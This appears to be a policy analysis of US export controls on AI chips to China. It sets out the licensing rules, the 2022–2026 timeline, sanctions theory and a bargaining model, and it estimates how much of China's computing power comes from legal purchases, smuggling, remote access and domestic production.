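# Are US export controls on AI chips an effective bargaining instrument in international negotiations?

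## What are the US controls on AI chips, and when did they become negotiable?

US export controls on AI chips forbid companies to send advanced AI processors to China and a number of other countries without a US government licence. The Biden administration introduced them on 7 October 2022 on grounds of national security. They cover the chips, the machines that make them and, since November 2026, some remote use of the chips from abroad. The second Trump administration has kept most of these rules. It has also made them part of trade talks with China, in which it has relaxed some, added others and suspended one under a truce.

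An export control can serve two purposes, denial and leverage. Denial means keeping a technology from a rival whatever the rival offers. Leverage means obtaining a concession by offering to lift the control or threatening to tighten it. A control can succeed at one without succeeding at the other. For example, a ban that badly slows Chinese AI companies works as denial even if Beijing never offers anything for its removal.

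### The chips and their makers

An AI chip is a processor built to do the calculations for training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images for computer games. The core work of an AI model is multiplying large grids of numbers, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, and a GPU has many small cores that do these multiplications at the same time. Developers of leading models split the work across thousands of chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power large models need doubles every six to ten months. Even DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for doing much with limited hardware, reportedly used a few thousand Nvidia chips.

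Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. AMD, also American, is a smaller competitor. Chip factories depend on a few toolmakers, including ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States. This concentration gave Washington a chokepoint, a supply that a rival needs and cannot soon replace. Chris McGuire, who led research at a congressional commission on AI before he joined the Biden administration, told The Wire China, a magazine on China's economy, that analysts had recognised the chokepoint by about 2020. He said they had also seen from the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei that the legal tools to exploit it existed.

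### How a control works

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act, which Trump signed in August 2018. It empowers the Commerce Department to list sensitive items and require licences to export them, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. The Act ties controls to national security or to specific foreign policy aims such as human rights, according to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The foreign policy category gives a president considerable discretion.

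The Act also lets BIS change a rule without asking for public comment. BIS used that power in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect the day it appeared. A president can therefore offer or withdraw a chip control during a negotiation without a vote in Congress.

Most of the controls require the seller to apply for a licence rather than banning sales outright. BIS and other agencies judge the application against a published policy, which may be a "presumption of denial", meaning the applicant should expect a refusal, or "case-by-case review", meaning the agencies weigh each sale. BIS can therefore loosen a control by changing this policy while leaving the chip on the list, as it did in January 2026 for Nvidia's H200.

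To decide which chips need a licence, BIS relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power:

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

MAC_TOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. The last term, b, is the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion steps per second on 8-bit numbers scores 2 × 1,000 × 8 = 16,000. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score, so a maker gains nothing by switching to shorter numbers. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts.

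The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia so slowed the data links on its A100 and H100 and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800, until BIS banned those too a year later. By January 2025, a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to put a chip in the strictest category. So was a TPP of 1,600 if the ratio of TPP to chip area was at least 5.92. Nvidia designed the H20 mainly for export and made it weak enough to avoid this category.

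Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparisons can be used to rank the three products that recur in the negotiations. Blackwell is Nvidia's newer generation, represented here by the B300.

| Chip | Computing power (H20 = 1) | Approximate TPP | Treatment for China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1 | 2,400 | Licence required; case-by-case review |
| H200 | 6.7 | 16,000 | Licence required; case-by-case review |
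| Blackwell B300 | 23.6 | over 55,000 | Licence required; presumption of denial |

The approximate TPP values come from those ratios and a TechCrunch calculation, reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, that 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s or H200s. The cap for case-by-case review is 21,000 TPP, so the H200 qualifies but Blackwell does not. The gaps between chips are smaller per dollar. A B300 delivers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as an H20 and 2.57 times as much as an H200. TPP also does not measure memory, which can limit an AI system as much as raw speed does. The January 2026 rule partly addresses this by also capping memory bandwidth.

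Other controls target specific buyers. The Entity List names companies and organisations that may not receive American technology without a licence. BIS added about ten Chinese companies a year between 2014 and 2018, by CSIS's count, and 264 in 2024. A listed company can sometimes buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule of September 2025 to prevent this. The rule automatically applies the same restrictions to any firm that is at least half owned by listed companies (Federal Register, 2025).

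US export controls can also apply to goods that never enter the United States. When the first Trump administration put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List in 2019, suppliers kept selling to it, arguing that their goods were not shipped from the United States. In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to items made anywhere with certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some of these, so the rule could stop TSMC in Taiwan from supplying Huawei. The Biden administration later based its chip controls on the same rule.

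### The steps from October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and the A800 and H800 fall under the ban.
- December 2024: BIS extends its reach over foreign-made chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024).
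- January 2025: BIS sets out further checks for chip factories in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme.
- May 2025: The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: The administration agrees to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China for a 15 percent share of the revenue, reversing its own ban.
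- 30 September 2025: BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule.
- 10 November 2025: BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year, under the trade truce that the two governments reached at Busan in South Korea.
- 8 December 2025: Trump announces H200 sales to China for a 25 percent fee, as JD Supra, a legal news service, recounts.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and weaker chips to case-by-case review.
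- November 2026: BIS prolongs the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026), and China extends its pause on new rare earth controls to the same day, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: A rule on remote access takes effect, which requires licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale.

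*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this record as a long-term trend towards wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts". The reversals cluster after May 2025.

### From security rule to bargaining item

Biden's officials presented the controls as a way to deny China advanced technology. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as semiconductors. His best-known statement against bargaining over the controls dates from September 2025, after he had left office, when he told The Wire China that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". The controls were already being negotiated by then, so the remark is as much a criticism of his successors as a record of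 what he said in government. But Matt Axelrod, who headed export enforcement at BIS under Biden, also recalled that Washington consistently denied Chinese accusations that it used export controls for economic leverage. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* likewise says that the United States used to refuse even to discuss trading such controls for commercial concessions.

US export controls became negotiable in May and June 2025. China had answered Trump's April tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers, chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Washington then imposed controls on chip design software and on ethane, a raw material for plastics. After talks in London in June, China pledged to resume more regular exports of critical minerals, and the United States agreed to remove the controls it had just imposed. Just Security interprets the ethane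 control as an effort to gain leverage, and it is hard to read it otherwise, because ethane is widely available elsewhere and has little to do with weapons. The episode also gave Beijing a reason to ask which older controls Washington might negotiate away.

The people making the decisions also changed. Current and former officials told The Wire China that BIS staff did not help draft the software controls, and that power over AI policy had moved to a few people in the White House and at the top of the Commerce Department. The remote access rule of November 2026 fits this account. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

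The US had treated export controls as negotiable before this period, most clearly in the case of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer. In April 2018 the Commerce Department cut ZTE off from American suppliers for breaking a sanctions settlement. Trump took up the company's case after an appeal from Xi Jinping and publicly linked it to the trade deal then under negotiation. By July the department had lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine and new management. CSIS holds that export controls were "never treated as bargaining chips" before this period, and that governments adjusted them only when an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed. That is a fair description of official doctrine, but the ZTE case shows that practice sometimes differed.

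Under Biden, Washington also bargained with its control of technology, though with partners. It asserted authority over ASML's machines until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls of its own. It also approved chip exports for a partnership between Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, after G42 had reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment. In both cases Washington wanted something closely related to the purpose of the control. The ZTE case was different, but that ban penalized one company and did not change the rules for a whole class of technology. In 2025 Washington took a new approach. It imposed controls on whole product lines partly to have something to give up, and traded them for eased restrictions on an unrelated supply.

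### Three strategies for AI exports

People disagreed about the purpose of the controls before the 2025 talks. In late 2024, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, interviewed dozens of officials, executives and analysts and sorted their views into three strategies. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) is mainly about third countries such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but the debate on China divides along the same lines.

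A strategy of control would limit the most advanced chips and models to a small group of allies. It appeals to national security officials and to analysts who expect dramatic advances in AI within a few years. If a short lead could decide the balance of power, even a brief delay to a rival would justify large sacrifices. Some supporters also argue that if more countries competed, everyone would have less time for safety testing. The strategy depends on an American lead in chips that may not last.

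Promotion, which Winter-Levy calls diffusion, means selling American AI widely and quickly so that other countries build on it. US technology companies and investors favour it, along with analysts who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. They think a few years' delay at the frontier matters little, but that lost sales fund foreign competitors and push customers towards Chinese suppliers.

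Under a leverage strategy, the US would sell chips on conditions. Some supporters, including Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, want conditions that concern AI itself, such as protecting models from theft, reporting accidents or keeping registers of chips. Traditional foreign policy specialists would ask for more, including distance from Huawei, votes at the United Nations and military access. Winter-Levy points out that both versions require the US to judge its own bargaining strength correctly. If it asks for too little, it gives away a strategic technology for minor favours, and if it asks for too much, buyers turn elsewhere. Bargaining also takes time, and Microsoft complained repeatedly about the wait for its G42 licences.

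American policy since 2025 has drawn on all three. The software controls of May 2025 were leverage, and the stated aim of the remote access rule of November 2026 is control. The H200 decision is harder to classify. Trump attached a fee to it, but Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the sales in the bureau's announcement by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". That is an argument for promotion, and it is hard to reconcile with bargaining, because China has less reason to offer anything in return for the sales if the United States gains from them anyway.

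## What makes a trade restriction useful in a negotiation?

In the literature on sanctions, the government that imposes a trade restriction is the sender and the one it hopes to influence is the target. For the restriction to give the sender leverage, it must hurt the target, the target must expect a concession to bring relief, and the sender must prefer that concession to keeping the restriction.

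### Denial, threats and inducements

Under a policy of denial, the country imposing the restriction asks for nothing in return. The United States and its partners followed this policy during the Cold War through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which tried to keep advanced military technology from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, describes how Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviets advanced milling machinery. Because the goal was denial, the sale was a failure no matter how much the Soviets paid.

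A sender that wants leverage can threaten to tighten the restriction unless the target complies, or it can offer an inducement by promising to relax the restriction if the target complies. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, pointed out that a threat burdens the sender when it fails, because only then does the sender have to carry it out, while an inducement burdens the sender when it succeeds, because the sender then has to deliver it. A threat can therefore be larger than necessary without adding to the sender's burden, provided the target believes it, but an inducement that is larger than necessary is wasteful. If Washington offers Blackwell chips for a concession that the H20 would have secured, it gives away more computing power than it needed to.

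Schelling also distinguished threats that deter from threats that compel. To deter, the sender announces a consequence and waits. To compel, it usually has to start the punishment and continue until the target acts, because a target that has only been threatened can wait. The American controls on ethane and chip design software in 2025 followed the second pattern. Washington had imposed them partly to bargain with, so it gave up little by removing them. By contrast, it adopted the AI chip controls to keep the chips from China, so whenever it relaxes them in a bargain, it gives up something it had wanted to withhold.

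An inducement must also be tied to a demand. The January 2026 terms for selling H200 chips to China imposed a 25 percent charge and capped sales at half of domestic American sales. Tech Policy Press' *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* describes these terms as part of a "transactional turn". But the charge comes out of a commercial sale and goes to the US Treasury. Beijing does not change any policy in return, so the charge by itself is closer to a tax than to a diplomatic concession.

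### Five conditions for leverage

Leverage depends on five conditions:

1. The target values the item.
2. The target cannot soon replace it.
3. The sender can bear the cost of withholding it.
4. The sender would really relax the restriction if the target paid.
5. The target cannot answer with equal harm.

A restriction's bargaining value depends on how much the target government wants the restricted good, which can differ from how much its companies want it. A Chinese AI company may want every Nvidia chip it can get while Beijing would rather it bought from Huawei. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that Beijing can approve imports selectively or make them conditional on purchases of domestic alternatives. It might do so because it places little value on American chips, or because it wants to look less eager than it is. Market share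 is also a poor guide to bargaining power. Dallas (2024) warns that American dominance in inputs such as chip design software gives coercive power only if the supply chain is linear and China needs the final product for its strategic aims. If either assumption is wrong, Washington is likely to overestimate its strength.

Whether the target can find a replacement depends largely on the structure of the market. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks tend to develop hubs, which are far better connected than other points, and that a state can use a hub against other states if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that allow such use. It can cut them off (the "chokepoint effect") or gather information from what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect"). The United States and its allies had both the authority and the institutions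 to exclude other countries from the messaging system through which banks arrange transfers. The United States could also gather information from the internet, but it had no institutions that would let it demand another state's exclusion.

The foreign direct product rule and the Export Control Reform Act give Washington the authority to cut a buyer off from AI chips. The buyer can still use the chips it already has, which gives it some time to look for others, whereas a bank cut off from the messaging system loses the service at once.

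Chokepoints also weaken over time. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, partly because smugglers get around the controls and partly because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. Smuggled chips directly replace licensed ones, so they reduce what Beijing would concede in exchange for relief. Better algorithms might not have that effect, because a company that gets more out of each chip may want more chips.

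A sender that withholds trade loses sales and, over time, customers. In a survey that CSIS published in March 2026, 54 percent of semiconductor and information technology companies said licensing delays had cost them business. Companies that want faster licences have an interest in saying so, but the losses are real. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) summarises the view of William Norris, a specialist in economic statecraft at Texas A&M University, that the sender must not only be able to bear such losses but also need the trade less than the target does. Schelling's analysis suggests that this is too strict. The driver of a new car can threaten to ram an old one, and the other driver may give way simply because they believe the threat, even though the new car would suffer the greater loss.

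An inducement requires a believable promise. Schelling observes that corporations benefit from the right to be sued, because without it nobody would lend them money or sign a contract with them. No court can hold governments to a bargain of this kind, and a president who can change a chip control at will has trouble making a binding commitment. One remedy is a published rule that sets out in advance who may buy what. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) preferred a system of country tiers to bespoke deals with individual governments, which it described as "bilateral horse-trading". Tiers leave a president with less to offer in any one negotiation, but they make the offer easier to believe. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that Washington has not settled what end state it wants from the controls. Beijing therefore cannot tell which concession would be enough.

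A government must be able to tolerate the lost sales from a restriction and also make a believable promise to lift it, but these two requirements conflict. A government that cares much more about denial than about sales can easily keep a restriction in place, but it will struggle to persuade the target that it would ever relax it. If the government is eager to sell, the target will readily believe the promise but may expect the restriction to be relaxed anyway and offer nothing.

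The condition on retaliation comes from an older debate. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, liberal scholars of international relations, held that global networks make states depend on one another, which makes coercion less effective. Farrell and Newman reply that many networks remain lopsided. Both views can be right about the United States and China, since a state can control the hub of one network and depend on another state in a second network. If the target can retaliate with equal harm, the sender may have to use its leverage to get the retaliation lifted, leaving both sides where they started.

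Even a restriction that meets all five conditions will not secure every concession. Norris adds that the demand must be proportionate, because no amount of economic pain will make a state give up an interest that it considers existential. Elliott, an economist who helped to compile the best-known record of sanctions, extends this point to rewards, arguing that neither pain nor promises will be enough if compliance threatens the target's hold on power or its national security. So the five conditions have to be judged against a particular demand. Beijing might grant a year of rare earth licences in exchange for access to the H200 but refuse to limit its military AI programmes in return for the same access.

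Denying China the chips depends on fewer of these conditions. It can succeed if China cannot replace the chips and the United States can tolerate the lost sales and any retaliation. The United States does not have to promise to relax the controls, and doing so may weaken them, because allies have less reason to join a control that Washington might trade away.

### How often do sanctions obtain concessions?

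Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott published the first large count of sanctions cases in 1985 and updated it in 1990. They identified 115 cases between 1914 and 1990 and judged 40 of them successful, or about 34 percent. The third edition, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), uses 174 case studies. E-International Relations cites it for a success rate of around a third for American sanctions, which it calls the most optimistic benchmark.

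Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes and accepted five. He argued that direct or indirect use of force had settled 18 of the others, and he found no evidence that the target had made the concession in another eight. He classed six as not economic sanctions and three as indeterminate. That leaves an overall success rate of about 4 percent. Pape argues that sanctions rarely work because nationalism makes people willing to endure hardship, modern states can find substitutes, and rulers can often shift the burden onto their opponents.

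Pape's definition of a sanction explains only six of the 35 cases he rejected, but it matters a good deal for AI chips. He counts only pressure intended to change a government's political behaviour, so he would call a US economic threat against China over human rights a sanction, but one over copyright a trade war. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, a summary of his article, describes those six cases as trade disputes. Pape does not dispute that economic pressure can be useful in such disputes. He also treats a strategic embargo, which denies a rival specific goods to hold back its military, as a separate strategy, and the 2022 chip controls fit that description.

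Pape's pessimism is therefore a serious warning about using chips to change China's military or political conduct. It applies much less to trading chips for rare earth supplies, although rare earths also go into weapons and the line between economic and political aims is not always clear.

Any count of sanctions that governments have imposed may also miss many successes, because a government doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. Baldwin, in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, lists this kind of selection bias among the field's unsolved problems of method. The figures also measure punishment far better than inducement. They contain little evidence on what happens when a government offers to lift a control it imposed for other reasons, and offers to sell AI chips are usually of this kind.

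Relations between the two governments also affect whether a restriction wins concessions. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, tested a model in which both sides look ahead to future disputes. A sender that expects many disputes is more willing to use pressure, even at a high cost to itself. A target that expects many concedes less, because a concession today could weaken it in the next dispute. The statistical tests strongly supported the model. Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, concluded that adversaries therefore impose sanctions often but rarely obtain concessions, while allies seldom use them but can obtain a lot. The record of US technology controls under Biden fits this pattern, since the Dutch government and G42 both moved towards Washington's position. But these are only two cases, and both partners had their own reasons to stay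 close to the United States.

Baldwin's main objection is that a success rate is not enough to decide whether to use sanctions, because a government also has to know their drawbacks and what the alternatives would achieve. A measure that usually fails but has few drawbacks can be a better choice than one that usually works but has serious drawbacks. In his earlier book *Economic Statecraft* (1985), he went further and argued that a sanction is at least partly successful if it harms a target that refuses to comply. Pape replied that no sanction could ever fail by this standard. He is right about bargaining, because harm that the target endures without giving way is not a concession. Baldwin's point about drawbacks and alternatives still holds, and it is especially important for AI chips because a bargain over them may reduce security.

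### Can a chip be both dangerous to sell and worth buying?

CSIS argues that the credibility of export controls suffers when Washington trades away measures that it had described as non-negotiable. Behind this complaint is a dilemma that applies to any bargain over a security control:

1. AI chips either matter greatly to the balance of power or matter little.
2. If they matter greatly, the United States should not sell them for anything that China would offer.
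3. If they matter little, China will not give much to get them.
4. Therefore the United States has no AI chip that is both safe to sell and valuable in a negotiation.

The opening premise is too crude, since importance comes in degrees and an H20 is far weaker than a Blackwell. But that difference alone does not make a bargain possible. The dilemma also depends on the unstated assumption that the harm to the United States always equals the benefit to China. If that were true, a weaker chip would lower both by the same amount, and the two sides would still have nothing to gain from a trade.

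Selling AI chips to China need not harm the United States as much as it benefits China. A Chinese company might use the chips for shopping recommendations or customer service, which would add to China's wealth but do little for its armed forces. American companies also earn money from the sale, which offsets part of the harm. Even the sale of important chips might be justified if China's concession improved American security. For example, China could license exports of rare earths for the American arms industry, and it may lose much less by doing so than the United States would gain.

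Schelling illustrates how linking two issues can make a deal possible. Suppose two parties, A and B, could carry out two projects. Each project costs 3 to whoever does it, and brings a benefit of 2 to A and 4 to B. Neither project on its own is worth doing for A, so B has to do both. But if B can credibly refuse to do anything unless A takes on one of them, A will agree, because it then pays 3 for benefits worth 4, and B's costs fall by half. Likewise, a negotiation that covers both chips and rare earths may have a solution even when one over chips alone does not.

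Rivalry weakens this reply. Part of the harm a chip sale does to the United States is China's gain, so the two countries' valuations tend to rise and fall together. If Washington counted every Chinese gain as an equal American loss, the dilemma would hold almost completely, and only the sales revenue would be left to bargain over. In Drezner's model, too, the country imposing sanctions does best when it cares least about how the gains are divided. Beijing also has good reason to hide how much it would concede, so American negotiators who claim that the two valuations differ are guessing at China's.

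### A worked example

The two valuations can also change at different speeds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that relief from a chip control is worth 40 to China and that the United States loses 30 by selling the chips, after counting the revenue. Both countries are better off if China loses less than 40 by making a concession in return and the United States gains more than 30 from it. If we assume for simplicity that the United States gains exactly what China loses, any concession worth between 30 and 40 makes a deal possible.

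Now suppose the value of relief falls by a quarter each year as Chinese chips improve, while the American cost stays at 30. After one year, relief is worth 30 and the two sides break even. After two years, it is worth 22.5 and no deal is possible.

Doubt about the promise has the same effect as delay. If China must pay first and sees only a 60 percent chance that Washington will keep its word, relief is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24 to it. That is below 30, so no deal exists even now. In general a deal requires

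p × V > C

where p is the chance that China assigns to the promise, V is the value of relief and C is the cost to the United States. With V at 40 and C at 30, China would have to put the chance above 75 percent. This is hard on an American government that really does intend to keep its word, because it bears the full cost of 30 while China discounts the benefit.

Lifting restrictions on a chip may also do less harm to the United States over time, because an old chip gives China less of an advantage as US companies and the US military move to newer ones.

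| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of relief to China | 40 | 30 | 22.5 |
| Value at a 60% chance of delivery | 24 | 18 | 13.5 |
| US cost if it stays constant | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| US cost if it falls by 25% a year | 30 | 22.5 | 16.9 |
| US cost if it falls by 40% a year | 30 | 18 | 10.8 |

If the cost of relief to the United States falls by 25 percent a year, as fast as its value to China, a deal remains possible indefinitely when China fully trusts the promise of relief. The gain to be shared shrinks, however, from 10 to 7.5 after one year and about 5.6 after two. If China sees only a 60 percent chance of delivery, a deal is never possible. If the cost instead falls by 40 percent a year, the gain under full trust rises from 10 to 12 after one year, which gives the United States a reason to wait. With a 60 percent chance of delivery, the two sides break even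 after one year. After two years a deal is possible, because relief is worth 13.5 to China, allowing for the chance that it isn't delivered, and costs the United States 10.8.

Which of these cases is realistic depends on why the United States withholds the chips. If it mainly fears that China will match the best American systems, an older chip soon becomes less dangerous. If it fears the total amount of computing power in China, an older chip sold in large numbers may remain nearly as harmful. Washington would then have to bargain early or not at all, because the chip's value to China would fall while the harm from selling it stayed high.

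Schelling's remedy for weak trust is to divide a bargain into small steps. The United States could release the relief in ten parts worth 4 each, with China making a concession in return for each part as it arrived. China would never risk more than one concession, and both sides would have a reason to keep to the deal so that the remaining exchanges went ahead. This works less well for American conditions on how China uses the chips, because compliance is hard to check after delivery.

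Even when a deal is possible, another may be better, as Baldwin's argument about alternatives implies. Suppose that a tariff cut would be worth 35 to China and be a loss of 15 to the United States. It would leave a gain of 20 to share, compared with 10 from a deal on chips. The United States would do better to offer the tariff cut and keep the chip control.

The sender's own conduct can make relief lose value faster. When the United States briefly restricted chip design software in 2025, Beijing moved funding to Chinese suppliers, and CSIS reports that the urgency continued after Washington lifted the controls. If a similar threat over AI chips raised the yearly fall in value from 25 to 40 percent, relief worth 40 today would be worth 24 in a year instead of 30. At a constant American cost of 30, a deal that would have broken even in a year would no longer be possible.

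## How much does China need American AI chips?

Analysts estimate that in early 2026 about two thirds of the computing power available to Chinese AI companies came from foreign chips, nearly all of them American designs, and that Chinese factories are unlikely to catch up before 2030. This dependence puts the United States in a strong position to deny China computing power, but gives it less leverage in a negotiation, because the Chinese government seems to want the chips much less than Chinese companies do.

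### Where China's computing power comes from

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed on 8-bit numbers. An H20 counts as about 0.15 and a newer B200 as about 2.5. Like TPP, the unit leaves out memory and software, so it undervalues the H20, whose fast memory suits it to inference (running a trained model for users).

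The fullest public estimate of China's AI compute comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by its analyst Aqib Zakaria. He put the total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100 chips, with 90 percent confidence that it was between 1.8 and 4.8 million.

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
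| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |

Zakaria trusts the figure for legal purchases most, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and their filings give a good idea of what they sold in China. About 1.5 million H20s make up nearly half of that figure. Huawei's Ascend processors, about 1.25 million of them, provide more than three quarters of the computing power from Chinese chips. The other Chinese makers provide much less. Cambricon's 170,000 chips are equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, and the 470,000 from Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, to about 70,000.

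His colleague Nick Corvino instead estimated how much computing power China's AI industry would need. His result, which ChinaTalk published a day later, was also about 2.8 million. The match is weaker evidence for that figure than it looks, because Corvino admits to a good deal of guesswork and Zakaria's range is wide.

Customs records in *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, suggest that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. China's share includes the chips it made itself.

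The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects China's computing power to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting. Overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of this, 2.8 million by the end of 2027, up from 1 million in 2026. US-designed chips would provide about 65 percent of the total. IFP made this forecast before Washington restricted remote access in November 2026. If the restriction removed every rented chip and Chinese companies replaced none of them, China would have 6 million H100-equivalents left, still more than it had in 2026.

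### Rented and smuggled chips

Nobody has a firm figure for remote access. Zakaria based his estimate on known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and a multiplier for undiscovered ones. He used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each unknown from a plausible range. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and lowered the estimate of remote access's share of China's computing power from more than a third to about a fifth. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts the share at roughly 30 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

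Rented chips make up a larger share of the computing power China can use to train leading models than of its total computing power, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do. ChinaTalk estimates that share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. In April, Zakaria had doubted that overseas clusters were of much use for large training runs, arguing that data takes too long to travel. ChinaTalk's later estimate is more convincing on this point, because a company can run a whole training job inside one foreign data centre, and the distance to China then hardly matters.

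Chinese companies were also trying to get many more of these chips. Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, applied to BIS for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a House of Representatives disclosure cited by ChinaTalk. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Approving them would have roughly doubled the computing power that China rents.

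Estimates of smuggling are somewhat better founded, because indictments and press investigations give some quantities. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. The first starts from alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up most of this: servers worth $2.5 billion that employees of the American manufacturer Supermicro allegedly diverted, and tens of thousands of chips apparently missing from the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The paper discounts the list for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales it up for undetected cases. Its central assumption is that investigators and reporters found a quarter of the total, which gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

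For its second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each handles, which gave about 700,000. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the computing power inside China, while ChinaTalk's lower figure implies about a quarter. Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's assumption that smugglers carried more of the powerful Blackwell chips. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

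Smuggling on this scale reduces what Beijing would concede for legal chips, but does not eliminate its reason to bargain. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and Nvidia does not service clusters built from them. Legal chips would be cheaper and easier to maintain, and companies could plan large data centres around them.

### What limits Chinese production

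*Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, its output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. The estimate most favourable to Huawei puts its share at 6 percent of Nvidia's output. The H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba requested in a single set of applications would have provided more computing power than all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

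The tightest limit is memory. An AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of each other and wired closely to the logic. Without fast memory the logic sits idle waiting for data. The foreign suppliers are Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and China's own producer, CXMT, began 2026 with very little output. Epoch AI reconstructed how Huawei could nevertheless reach 1.5 million chips:

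- 750,000 chips use a slower type of memory that CXMT makes in quantity.
- 430,000 use HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier.
- 240,000 use new Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

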